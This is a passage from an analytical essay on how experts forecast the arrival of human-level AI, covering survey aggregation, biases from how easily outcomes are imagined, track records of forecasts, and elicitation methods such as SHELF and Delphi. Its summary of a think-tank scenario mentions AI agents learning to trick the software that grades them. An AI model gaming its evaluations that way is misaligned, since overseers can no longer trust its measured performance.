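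| Estimate | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, average of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone, average of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The combined estimate reaches 80% earlier than either of the others because Adamczewski used the median. Mixing the two groups and keeping the average could not have produced this result. Suppose three forecasters give 5%, 10% and 60% for one year, and 30%, 95% and 100% for a much later one. The average rises from 25% to 75%, while the median rises from 10% to 95%. The median starts lower and ends higher because it ignores how far the outliers are from the middle forecast. This matters a great deal for late dates, because the sceptic who still gives only 30% no longer pulls the estimate down. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median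 is an improvement and moderate confidence in combining the two questions.

Combining the HLMI and FAOL answers assumes that both groups were forecasting the same event and that their errors roughly cancel. If the HLMI group was thinking only of well-defined tasks, the FAOL answers are the better forecast of AGI and the combined date of 2073 is too early. If many in the FAOL group were thinking of adoption, 2073 is too late. Adamczewski replies that Grace and colleagues already combine fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree, so anyone who objects to combining should want those reported separately too. The comparison is only partly fair, because nobody doubts that the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers concern the same event.

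His practical reason is stronger. People remember one number, so when AI Impacts publishes two, they choose one. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. AI Impacts had done the same in its summary of the previous round, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, where it led with HLMI and admitted to "biasedly" leaving out the FAOL answers.

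A reader who sees only "50% by 2047" doesn't learn that another group, randomly assigned to the question about occupations, gave a much later date. The omission matters most for late dates. In Adamczewski's version of the older method, the chance of arrival by 2110 is 80% for HLMI and 50% for FAOL, which leaves 20% and 50% respectively for everything after that. The 50% is rough because half of the FAOL sample never answered about a year beyond 2073. But anyone who argues from the HLMI date that AI researchers neglect late arrival has to explain why the researchers asked about occupations gave it a much higher probability.

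## Whether late and unusual arrival dates are harder to imagine

The argument that forecasters neglect late dates assumes that paths to those dates are harder to picture than paths to near ones. How hard they are to picture depends on why AGI is late. Present methods might get there slowly, or they might fail and researchers might have to find new ones. A war, a ban, an agreed slowdown or a financial slump could delay the work. Or AGI might never arrive. A forecaster needs a detailed story to picture some of these outcomes, but she assumes others when she pictures nothing in particular.

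### Four ways for AGI to be late

| Outcome | What a forecaster can assume without a story | What a full story would have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods reach AGI after 2075 | Progress is slow | Why progress slows so much without stopping |
| A different method reaches AGI after 2075 | Somebody will think of something | What the method is, and why nobody found it sooner |
| An outside event delays AGI beyond 2075 | Nothing, since she has to think of the event | Why the delay lasts for decades |
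| AGI never arrives | Life goes on much as it does now | Why nobody succeeds, however long people try |

Slower progress with present methods is easy to imagine, but an ordinary slowdown doesn't produce a late arrival date. AI companies have been using more computing power and more researchers every year, and neither can grow this fast forever. Even Lifland and Kokotajlo, who expect AGI soon, think that growth in both will slow. Suppose AGI is ten years away at the present pace. If the pace halves now, AGI arrives in 2046. For AGI to arrive after 2075, the pace would have to fall to a fifth of its present level and stay there for fifty years.

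Nobody can picture an uninvented method in working detail, but people can easily imagine a scenario that leaves the method unspecified. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises panel members' reasons for their forecasts about AI and science. Several thought that AI would need "entirely new architectures" to solve the hardest problems in mathematics, and some suggested neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logical rules. The idea of a different method is therefore familiar to many experts. But an unknown method could arrive in 2030 or in 2090, so a forecaster who takes the idea seriously still has to decide how to spread the probability of its arrival over the years.

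Wars, bans and slumps are probably the easiest of these outcomes to picture, since people have lived through similar events or read about them. Long delays are harder to picture. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2040, a five-year slump moves it to 2045. Delaying it to 2075 would take seven such slumps or a single interruption of 35 years. A ban could last that long, but governments would have to keep enforcing it while computing power became cheaper and more people learned how to use it. Most such delays would move probability to the middle of the century. If a survey mentions these events, respondents could therefore assign too much probability to late dates if they find a ban easy to imagine and don't consider how long it would last.

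"Never" is easy to picture if it means the present carrying on, but taken literally it covers every century to come. Some people who choose it may only mean that they don't expect AGI in their lifetime. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey about AI that has experiences, the public gave "never" a higher probability than AI researchers did. That would make sense if people choose "never" when they have no route in mind. But members of the public may also be more inclined to think that no machine could ever feel anything.

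Which arrival dates are hard to imagine depends largely on what a forecaster takes for granted. Someone who assumes the world will stay as it is has to imagine how AGI could arrive at all, while someone who assumes the present trend will continue has to imagine why it wouldn't arrive soon. The first assumption was natural in 2010, when AI played little visible part in most people's work, and the second is more natural now. If ease of imagining does distort forecasts, the distortion may have changed direction since then. One person can also make both assumptions, expecting the trend to continue in software but hospitals and courts to stay as they are.

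### Scenarios that stop in 2029

People can also rely on scenarios that others have imagined. Nobody seems to have counted published AI scenarios by date, but the best known cover only a few years. AI 2027 reaches superintelligence within three years of its publication. The debate about timelines has also shifted toward nearer dates. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner observed in 2025 that "long" timelines now often means ten to twenty years, which would have counted as short before ChatGPT. A forecaster who follows that debate will hear many arguments for 2030 over 2040 and very few about 2080.

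Even scenarios in which progress stalls tend to end early. *The future of AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios for policymakers, each with two endings. In "Plateau", AI companies run out of high-quality text to train on. Their AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks, and a trade war and an economic downturn make investors cautious. One company then bets on a last enormous training run. In one ending the run disappoints and AI stocks collapse, and in the other it succeeds and progress resumes.

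Both endings stop in 2029. Someone who has read "Plateau" can picture how AGI might fail to arrive by then, but still has no picture of it arriving in 2080, or of what researchers did in the fifty years between. The scenario gives readers a reason to lower their probability for the next few years, but no indication of where to move that probability.

To choose its scenarios, CFG says it started with 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and kept nine. Each could turn out one of two ways, which gives 512 combinations. The team discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. One of the nine factors was a binding agreement to restrict advanced AI, signed by at least 20 countries or regions including the United States, the EU and China. CFG left out a global recession, a public backlash and the loss of Taiwan's chip factories because it regarded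 them as earlier causes that matter mainly through their effect on other factors. A recession, for example, makes it less likely that AI will automate AI research this decade.

That is a sensible way to keep 25 factors manageable, but it combines several distinct causes of delay into a single "no" beside automated AI research. Support theory suggests that readers may therefore give those causes too little weight.

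The team also left out a scenario in which anyone can download powerful AI models and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely", but because policymakers have more need to prepare for misuse. Any organisation that writes scenarios to help people make decisions has to select them by usefulness in this way. The number of published stories about an outcome therefore depends partly on how useful those stories are, and a reader who treats it as a guide to probability will be misled. This is also good evidence for the argument's second premise, that ease of imagining can vary for reasons unrelated to likelihood.

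People can write scenarios for the late century even though it is distant. One of CFG's models was the Shared Socio-economic Pathways, a set of climate research scenarios that run to 2100. They describe broad trends in population, income and inequality, with no month-by-month events. A detailed story of AGI in 2080 would be mostly invention, since even the transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates only from 2017. But a forecaster could estimate how long research might take if present methods failed without writing such a story, just as climate researchers estimate emissions without naming the power stations.

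Writing a vivid story about the near future doesn't seem to make people neglect late arrival dates either. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo thought that AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was most likely to arrive in 2028. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance to dates after 2050. For superintelligence, his 90th percentile was 2195 and Lifland's was 2165. They may have kept these long tails because they work with mathematical models, which can give late dates some probability without anyone having to imagine a story.

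### "I can't see how"

The rival argument is about people who try and fail to picture AGI arriving soon. Yudkowsky made a version of it in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, arguing that researchers who call AGI decades away are often reporting that they don't know how to build it with their present tools and find those tools hard to use. But researchers don't know how to make a breakthrough until shortly before they make it, so their ignorance is little evidence of whether it is two years away or fifty. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought it very unlikely that uranium could sustain a chain reaction, but three years later he was in charge of the first one.

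These examples show that people can fail to see how to do something shortly before they do it. They don't show how often that happens, because Yudkowsky chose cases that ended in success. Many physicists in the 1950s couldn't have said how to build a practical fusion power station, and they would have been right to expect a long wait. To know how much weight "I can't see how" deserves, we would need to compare how often experts thought this about technologies that arrived soon afterwards and about technologies that didn't.

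The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote about a related mistake in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He was discussing fear of AI, but the reasoning applies to dates as well. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that within a year she will see an AI do something that makes her give AGI by 2035 a probability of 60%. If she doesn't see it, she will say 10%. Today she should therefore say

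0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

A forecaster who says 20% may be waiting until she can picture AGI before she takes it seriously. She could make the same mistake about late dates. If she expects the next few training runs to disappoint, and knows this would make a long delay seem real to her, she should already give late dates some of the extra probability she would give them then.

Some experts in the LEAP survey couldn't see how AI would solve major problems in mathematics. In August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. According to LEAP, those who gave low probabilities often wrote that the problems would require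 deep conceptual breakthroughs, which the present kind of AI could not produce. One expert in the field thought that current AI could apply known techniques but was incapable of creative mathematics.

Forecasters who gave high probabilities often had a specific path in mind. In January 2025, the head of Google DeepMind had said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Journalists later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Forecasters with low estimates mostly didn't mention his statement. Ease of imagining would produce this pattern, but the statement was also evidence. Someone who raised her estimate because a leading laboratory reported progress was reasoning well, even if the report also helped her picture the result.

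Low forecasts had other causes too. Some experts pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and some had read the prize rules, which don't allow an award until at least two years after publication.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also worked on the survey, said he tried not to let his own difficulty with these problems affect his forecast too much. He noted that machines are sometimes good at what people find hard, and that an AI with enough computing power might not struggle with problems he might find extremely difficult. He gave AI a 40% chance by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The experts' medians were 20.4% and 60%, and the superforecasters' median for 2030 was 20.5%.

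### The proofs of 2026

OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, a year after the survey. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed two months later. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge found it with Anthropic's AI model Claude and announced it on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several proof-checkers by the next day.

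The experts' forecasts may be less wrong than they seem, because the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution. The institute can't accept either proof before late 2028, so the 10% that the median expert gave to 2027 was, if anything, too high. For the one problem that people had solved before, the award came more than seven years after publication. A similar gap now would run past 2030, so the 20% for that year could turn out to be reasonable even though the mathematics was finished four years earlier.

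The rules matter much less for the 2040 estimates. The institute would have well over a decade to accept a solution, so an expert who gave 60% must have doubted mainly that AI would find one. A quarter of the experts gave less than about 30%, and a tenth gave 10% or less. These experts thought AI was unlikely to find a solution within fifteen years, but it found one within a year.

AI Impacts had asked a simpler question in December 2024. Todd reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of this kind. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance by 2054 would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who expected such progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

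### How other forecasts have done

Mathematics was an extreme case, but forecasters have underestimated AI on many other questions. The research organisation Epoch AI scored 421 people on their forecasts of AI progress in 2025. Most of them were recruited through social media and a newsletter. As a group, they expected AGI much sooner than most people do. Half thought HLMI would exist by 2030, and 90% thought it would by 2040. The LEAP forecasts come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The other forecasts and several of the later results come from Todd.

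| Measure | Forecasters | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | Epoch AI's 421 | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | Epoch AI's 421 | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | Epoch AI's 421 | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Epoch AI's 421 | $16 billion by end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
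| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | Epoch AI's 421 | 2% by end of 2025 | 0.6% |
| FrontierMath | LEAP experts | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | LEAP experts | 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

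The result for hard programming problems comes from a test of only fifteen problems. The AI model that scored 33% solved five, and earlier models had together already solved three. But the direction of the errors is fairly consistent. Forecasters who already expected AGI soon came close on most benchmarks but forecast only half the actual revenue. LEAP's experts, who expected AGI later, were less accurate.

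There are exceptions. Forecasters overestimated progress on software repairs and public concern about technology, which is one of the things that could lead to a ban. Most of them, including Todd, also correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far. AI 2027 described fast progress in more detail than almost any other forecast, and it had errors in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the best AI scored 74.5% on software repairs in mid-2025, while the scenario predicted 85%. OpenAI reached a value of $500 billion about four months later than the leading company in the story, but its revenue was slightly ahead. "Plateau" has been less accurate. In that scenario, progress flattens by late 2026, when AI was in fact proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century.

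This evidence counts against the idea that people generally overrate early progress because it is easy to picture, and if anything it favours the rival argument. But forecasters can underestimate progress for reasons unrelated to imagination. Todd explains that AI began to improve faster in 2024 and that he didn't know whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected benchmark scores to rise in smaller steps than they do when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, where a score that has doubled from 2% to 4% will next double to 8%.

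The revenue forecasts also have a mundane explanation. Many respondents took the survey's figure of $4.7 billion and multiplied it by two or three. That figure was out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the true one was about $6.4 billion, and revenue then grew 4.8 times. Even someone who tripled the correct figure would have forecast $19.2 billion, which was still too low. On the cybersecurity benchmark, some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores for fear of attracting unwelcome attention. Picturing this specific scenario led them to forecast scores that were too low.

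The ranges that people gave suggest that they were overconfident on some questions but not others. Some respondents gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. For software repairs, 87% of the ranges contained it, slightly more than expected, but for revenue only 58% did. People left too little room for an unusually large result on the one question where growth was far outside their experience. If they also leave too little room for unusually late AGI arrival dates, the reason would be similar, but these forecasts looked only a year ahead.

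### What a year of progress says about 2075

The same forecaster can underrate both early and late dates, so we can't tell from the track record whether people neglect late ones. The track record can still change the probability we should give late dates, and how much depends on how closely current progress is related to the date of AGI.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AGI won't arrive by 2075, and then AI improves faster than she expected. If such progress is three times as likely in futures where AGI arrives by then as in futures where it doesn't, her estimate should fall to 12.5%. If it is only 1.2 times as likely, because AI could do very well on benchmarks and then stall for decades on something else, her estimate should fall only to 26%.

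Epoch AI's results slightly support the smaller change. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it earlier, but the difference was small and could easily be due to chance. People who agree about next year's scores can still disagree about AGI because they disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away partly for this reason. But hardly any of the 421 respondents expected HLMI after 2040, so the comparison is almost no evidence about forecasters who expect it after 2075.

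Scored forecasts are also a selected group. Researchers can only score forecasts on questions that already have answers, and they mostly ask about things AI might soon do. Nobody can yet score a forecast that a treaty will hold for forty years, or that present methods will stop improving in 2032.

No published study seems to have measured how easily people can picture different AGI outcomes and compared this with the dates those people give. The closest material is probably the 1.7 million words that LEAP's participants wrote to explain their forecasts, which Murphy and colleagues describe. Readers who hadn't seen the forecasts could mark which explanations describe a definite path to the outcome, and a researcher could check whether the people who wrote them gave that outcome a higher probability. This would measure whether people had a path in mind more than how easily they imagined it,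 and some may have thought of the path only after choosing a number. A new study could avoid the second problem by asking AI researchers to rate how easily they can picture each of the four late outcomes, then asking for their dates some weeks later.

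## Survey methods meant to correct these distortions

Engineers, ecologists and intelligence analysts also need probabilities for events with little data, and they have developed careful methods of elicitation, which means turning a person's beliefs into stated probabilities. If these methods removed the effects of imaginability and AI surveys used them, the argument that forecasters neglect late dates would fail at its fourth premise. Most of them can detect conflicts among a forecaster's answers, but a forecaster who has overlooked most of the paths to late arrival can still give fully consistent answers.

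### Several points on one curve

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) for workshops with a small group of experts. The experts all read the same summary of the evidence, then each privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values of a quantity. Next they write down the median and the quartiles, which are the values they think the quantity has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. The extremes come first because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it. A facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the expert other probabilities it implies, so that the expert can revise anything that looks wrong. Finally, the experts discuss their differences and agree on a curve that an impartial observer of the discussion might accept.

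Suppose a forecaster gives 2040 as her median for AGI and 2033 and 2056 as her quartiles. A lognormal curve, a common choice for waiting times, passes through all three points and gives a 13% chance of arrival after 2075. If she had thought the chance was 5%, she has to change either that figure or her upper quartile. This check can show that her probability for late arrival doesn't fit the rest of her forecast, but it can't show that 2056 is too early because she failed to picture a slower path. The 13% also depends on the choice of curve, since other curves through the same points could give a higher or lower figure. Like the gamma curves in the ESPAI analysis, a lognormal curve assigns no probability to AGI never arriving.

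SHELF's fixed-probabilities questions may measure forecasting skill better than questions that ask people to assign probabilities to ranges. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as an exchange rate. In one format, people divided 100% among five ranges. In the other, they named the values that the quantity had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and last forecasting surveys was 0.58 when they named values and 0.26 when they divided up probabilities. Accuracy in the surveys between those two explained 66% of the variation when people named values and 17% when they divided up probabilities.

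This is evidence of reliability, but reliable forecasts can still be biased, because a person can predict too early a date every time. Zhu and colleagues also had to score the two formats by different rules, which may account for part of the gap. The better-performing format also confused some people, who gave values that rose and then fell, as if they were drawing a bell curve. The experiment helps a team identify good forecasters, but it doesn't settle which of ESPAI's two question types gives better AGI dates.

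No large survey of AGI dates seems to have used the full SHELF procedure. ESPAI collects three points from each person but doesn't show people the resulting curve, and when answers conflicted, the team discarded them instead of asking respondents to reconsider. LEAP gives respondents more feedback. According to Murphy and colleagues, its software usually rejects quartiles in the wrong order, and respondents can drag points on a chart that shows past data. The LEAP team had to adjust or exclude fewer than 1% of forecasts. However, LEAP's fitted curves extend beyond the quartiles people give, into the range where the late AGI dates lie, and Murphy and colleagues warn that the results may be less reliable there.

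### Dividing the future in two ways

A survey team that suspects partition dependence can give different respondents different sets of options and average the results. In the earlier example, a forecaster who believed there was a 20% chance of a late date stated 21.5% when one of the four options covered it and 36.5% when three did. The average, 29%, is further from her belief than her first answer. Averaging cancels the distortion only if the equal shares average out to what people believe.

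The two answers are more useful as a pair of equations. If w is the weight on equal shares and b is the belief, then

21.5% = w × 25% + (1 − w) × b

36.5% = w × 75% + (1 − w) × b

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 15% = w × 50%, so w is 0.3 and b is 20%. If respondents were randomly assigned to the two sets of options, a team could do the same calculation with group averages. It would have to estimate w on the AGI question itself, because the weights implied by Ding and Feldman's replication ran from 4% to 47%. The method also assumes that w is the same for both sets of options.

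Even if it worked perfectly, this correction would recover only what people believe. If difficulty picturing a late arrival had already lowered the forecaster's belief in it from 20% to 10%, the equations would give 10%.

ESPAI's two question types come closest to this design, but the survey team averages the answers without estimating what causes the gap between them. LEAP may provide better evidence. In reply to Bouchard's criticism of LEAP's three-scenario question, one of its researchers said the team was testing wording and answer format within the panel and would publish the results.

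### Making the answers add up

When separate probabilities for all the possible outcomes add up to more than 100%, an analyst can scale them down. The simplest way is to divide each by the total. Another is to find the set of probabilities that adds up to 100% and is nearest to the original answers, in the sense that the squared changes have the smallest sum. Here are both methods applied to the physicians' 164% for the heart attack patient:

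| Outcome | Original average | Divided by the total | Nearest set that adds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% | 8.5% | 0% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% | 15.9% | 9.3% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% | 33.5% | 38.3% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% | 42.1% | 52.3% |

Whichever outcome happens, the adjusted answers in the last column are guaranteed to have a smaller total squared error than the originals, a result that goes back to the statistician Bruno de Finetti. If the patient dies in hospital, for example, the error falls from 1.59 to 1.43, even though the adjusted forecast gave that outcome a probability of zero. But no doctor should tell a heart attack patient that he can't die in hospital. Dividing by the total gives a more sensible answer here, though it doesn't guarantee a smaller error in every case.

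An adjustment of this kind spreads the correction across all the answers, regardless of where the error came from. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, a 20% chance of it from 2041 to 2075, and a 30% chance of it later or never. If she answers three separate questions, and each answer is pulled 30% of the way from her belief towards 50%, she states 50%, 29% and 36%, a total of 115%. Dividing each answer by the total gives 43%, 25% and 31%. These add up to 100%, apart from rounding, but the first answer, which matched her belief before the adjustment, is now too low.

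A respondent whose answers already total 100% gets no correction, even if she has badly neglected late dates. AI surveys mostly prevent inconsistent answers or remove them afterwards. LEAP requires the probabilities for its scenarios to total 100%, and ESPAI drops sets of answers in which the probability falls at later dates. Neither practice restores probability to outcomes that respondents never considered.

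### Writing out the neglected paths

If forecasters neglect late dates because they can't picture how AGI would arrive then, the obvious remedy is to have them write a scenario in which it does. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried something similar with political experts, as he describes in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts judged the likelihood of possible futures for Japan and for Canada, including Quebec's secession, and worked through scenarios leading to them.

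After the scenario exercise, experts' probabilities for a set of outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen, added up to well over 100%. Each story made its own ending seem more likely, and the experts didn't lower their probabilities for the other endings enough to compensate. The effect was stronger among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas, than among hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but the exercise made their forecasts less accurate. They seem to have been good at finding something believable in every scenario.

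A survey team could have forecasters write scenarios for every period and then rescale the answers. Suppose a forecaster starts with 40% for AGI by 2035, 40% for 2036 to 2075 and 20% for later or never, and writing a scenario for each period adds ten percentage points to its estimate.

| Arrival of AGI | Before | After writing scenarios | Rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 40% | 50% | 38.5% |
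| 2036 to 2075 | 40% | 50% | 38.5% |
| After 2075 or never | 20% | 30% | 23.1% |

The late share has risen, as the designers hoped, but the increase has nothing to do with the quality of the late scenario. Adding b to each of n options and then rescaling gives

(p + b) / (1 + n × b)

which is the same as putting a weight of n × b / (1 + n × b) on equal shares. With three options and ten points each, that weight is 0.3/1.3, or 23%. The exercise has therefore recreated partition dependence. Had the team divided late dates into three periods and asked for a scenario for each, the late share would have risen further.

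Asking only for late scenarios would be worse, because it would raise the probability people give to late arrival whether or not they had neglected it. It also matters a lot which answer is used. Hill's search planners gave the ways out of the search area a large combined probability but barely changed their overall estimate.

Writing out scenarios before forecasting could still help if it reminded people of something relevant. A team could test this with questions that resolve within a year or two. One group of AI researchers would write out how a benchmark score could stay low, another would write out how it could rise quickly, and a third would write nothing. All three would forecast the score, and the team would later check which group came closest. Better forecasts over one year wouldn't guarantee better forecasts over fifty, but if the exercise made short-term forecasts worse, it would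 be a poor choice for long-term ones.

LEAP's respondents write a lot, mostly to defend their forecasts. Experts' explanations average 92 words, and the team gives prizes for the best. In its first wave, LEAP also asked people to describe the main cognitive limitations of AI in their own words. The team then used the answers, such as shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory, as the options for a question in the next wave. The same two steps would suit questions about what could delay AGI or bring it early, because the options would then depend less on what the survey's designers could imagine.

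Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, came closer to the remedy. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, which drew attention to both early arrival and delay. The institute's summary gives the panel's AGI dates but not the answers to this question. To learn whether thinking about such factors changes the dates, the institute would have to ask half of the panel this question before asking for dates and the other half afterwards.

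Another technique starts from events that could change a forecaster's mind. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with conditional trees, sets of questions about nearer events on which a long-term forecast depends. For example, a forecaster might estimate the chance that governments sign a strict treaty by 2030, then give her dates for AGI with and without one. The two sets of dates, weighted by that chance, should average to her overall forecast. If they don't, she may have neglected the treaty. But the tree covers only the events that someone thought to include.

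### Discussion in groups

Experts with different specialities may think of causes of delay that the others miss. If each of five experts independently has a 30% chance of thinking of a particular cause, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If they have all read the same papers and would all miss the same things, the chance stays near 30%.

The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, lets experts share such knowledge without the most senior or talkative person dominating. Experts answer anonymously, a facilitator circulates a summary of the answers and often the reasons, and everyone may revise, a process that can continue for several rounds. In a 2001 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted twelve experiments in which Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate judgments, two in which they were less accurate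 and two ties. Most of the questions in those experiments had answers that researchers could check, unlike the date of AGI.

The ecologist Mark Burgman and colleagues developed a related protocol called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert investigates the question alone and gives a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess, and the probability that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. The group discusses the answers, the experts privately give second estimates, and the facilitator averages them. Unlike SHELF, IDEA doesn't require agreement. The discussion can reveal that experts read the question differently, which might have helped the people who forecast "every task" and "every occupation".

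Evidence from forecasting tournaments also favours working together. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* reports that teams were somewhat more accurate in a tournament on geopolitical events run by a US intelligence research agency. The teams shared information, divided up the research and received about an hour of training material on topics such as how often similar events had happened in the past. But those forecasters learned within months or years how they had done. Forecasts of AGI dates have the same problem that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe for existential risks in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*: feedback is slow, and good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

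The most thorough group exercise that included AGI dates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks made forecasts alone and in teams. The organisers rewarded accuracy and also explanations that helped others forecast better. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the AI results. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Up to 32 superforecasters and 15 experts answered it, and these are the medians:

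| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |

Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2100 puts the superforecasters' probability of a late date at about 52% and the experts' at about 35%. Neither group seems to have had much trouble assigning probability to the distant future. Both groups gave earlier dates when asked about an "advanced AI", which had to pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, among other requirements. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, and the experts' median was 2046. This was a fixed-probabilities question, so the difference is in the same direction as in ESPAI, but the two questions here asked about different events.

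The teams' written summaries show that people discussed paths to both early and late arrival. Some expected larger versions of existing models to be enough. Others thought deep learning was a dead end, or pointed to 75 years of failed optimistic predictions. One team noted that a war could halt progress but an arms race could speed it up. Another wrote that most of its members might be drastically underestimating near-term advances. Hadshar quotes a team that traced its disagreement to whether people extrapolated from the latest models or took the long view, and listing causes would not remove that difference.

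*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after discussing it. This doesn't necessarily mean the discussion failed, because people who converge may only be copying one another.

In the months after the tournament, many of the same people answered a survey alone and without rewards for accuracy. The median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, which is troubling because those who had also answered the tournament question had given 21% by 2050. The definitions differed, since the later survey required AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world to the same degree. ChatGPT's release during the survey period should, if anything, have raised the figure.

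Another result is harder to explain by differences in definition. The survey asked for the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as any scenario in which the world economy in one year exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. It also asked, without mentioning AI, whether growth would pass that threshold by 2100.

| Group | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | The same growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
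| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts | 15% | 5% |

The later deadline includes everything that the earlier one does, so its probability can't be lower. The matching numbers of respondents suggest that the same people answered both questions. If they did, the medians would have followed this rule had every forecaster followed it. Some people probably ignored the definition and thought of "transformative AI" as something less extreme. But the name also helps people imagine how explosive growth could come about, much as an invasion of Poland helped people imagine how diplomatic relations could break down. The description affected these forecasters even though they had spent four months discussing such questions.

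### Weighting experts by test questions

If some experts are less prone to these errors than others, a survey could give them more weight. In mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model, experts first answer perhaps ten test questions from their field whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. For each question, they give three values, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. An expert scores well if about nine in ten true values fall between the lowest and highest values and about half fall below the middle one. Narrower ranges also improve the score. An expert whose 90% ranges miss the true value half the time gets little or no weight on the survey's main questions.

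Studies that hold back some of the test questions to check the weights have usually found that a weighted average of the experts' estimates is better than a simple average. The size of the advantage is less certain, and Robert Clemen found no clear advantage in an early check. Weighting corrects overconfidence if the experts who are overconfident about the test questions are also overconfident about the question of interest.

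That condition is hard to meet for AGI. Test questions could cover next year's benchmark scores or AI revenue, on which Epoch AI's respondents were very overconfident. But those who expected human-level AI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it earlier, so weighting respondents by their accuracy would hardly have changed the combined estimate of when AGI arrives. It would also favor people who are good at picturing the next year, which may take different skills from allowing for a method that nobody has invented.

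No major survey of AGI dates seems to have used Cooke's weights, although LEAP collects the data needed to calculate them. Murphy and colleagues compared some of the public's forecasts with the same people's accuracy in earlier studies. All the correlations were weak, between −0.2 and 0.27. People with poorer records tended to expect faster progress in drug discovery and self-driving taxis, and a higher chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem. Weighting the public's forecasts by past accuracy would therefore have slightly lowered the estimated chance of AI helping to solve such a problem. About a year later, OpenAI released its solution to one of them, Navier–Stokes.

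### The same people and the LEAP dates

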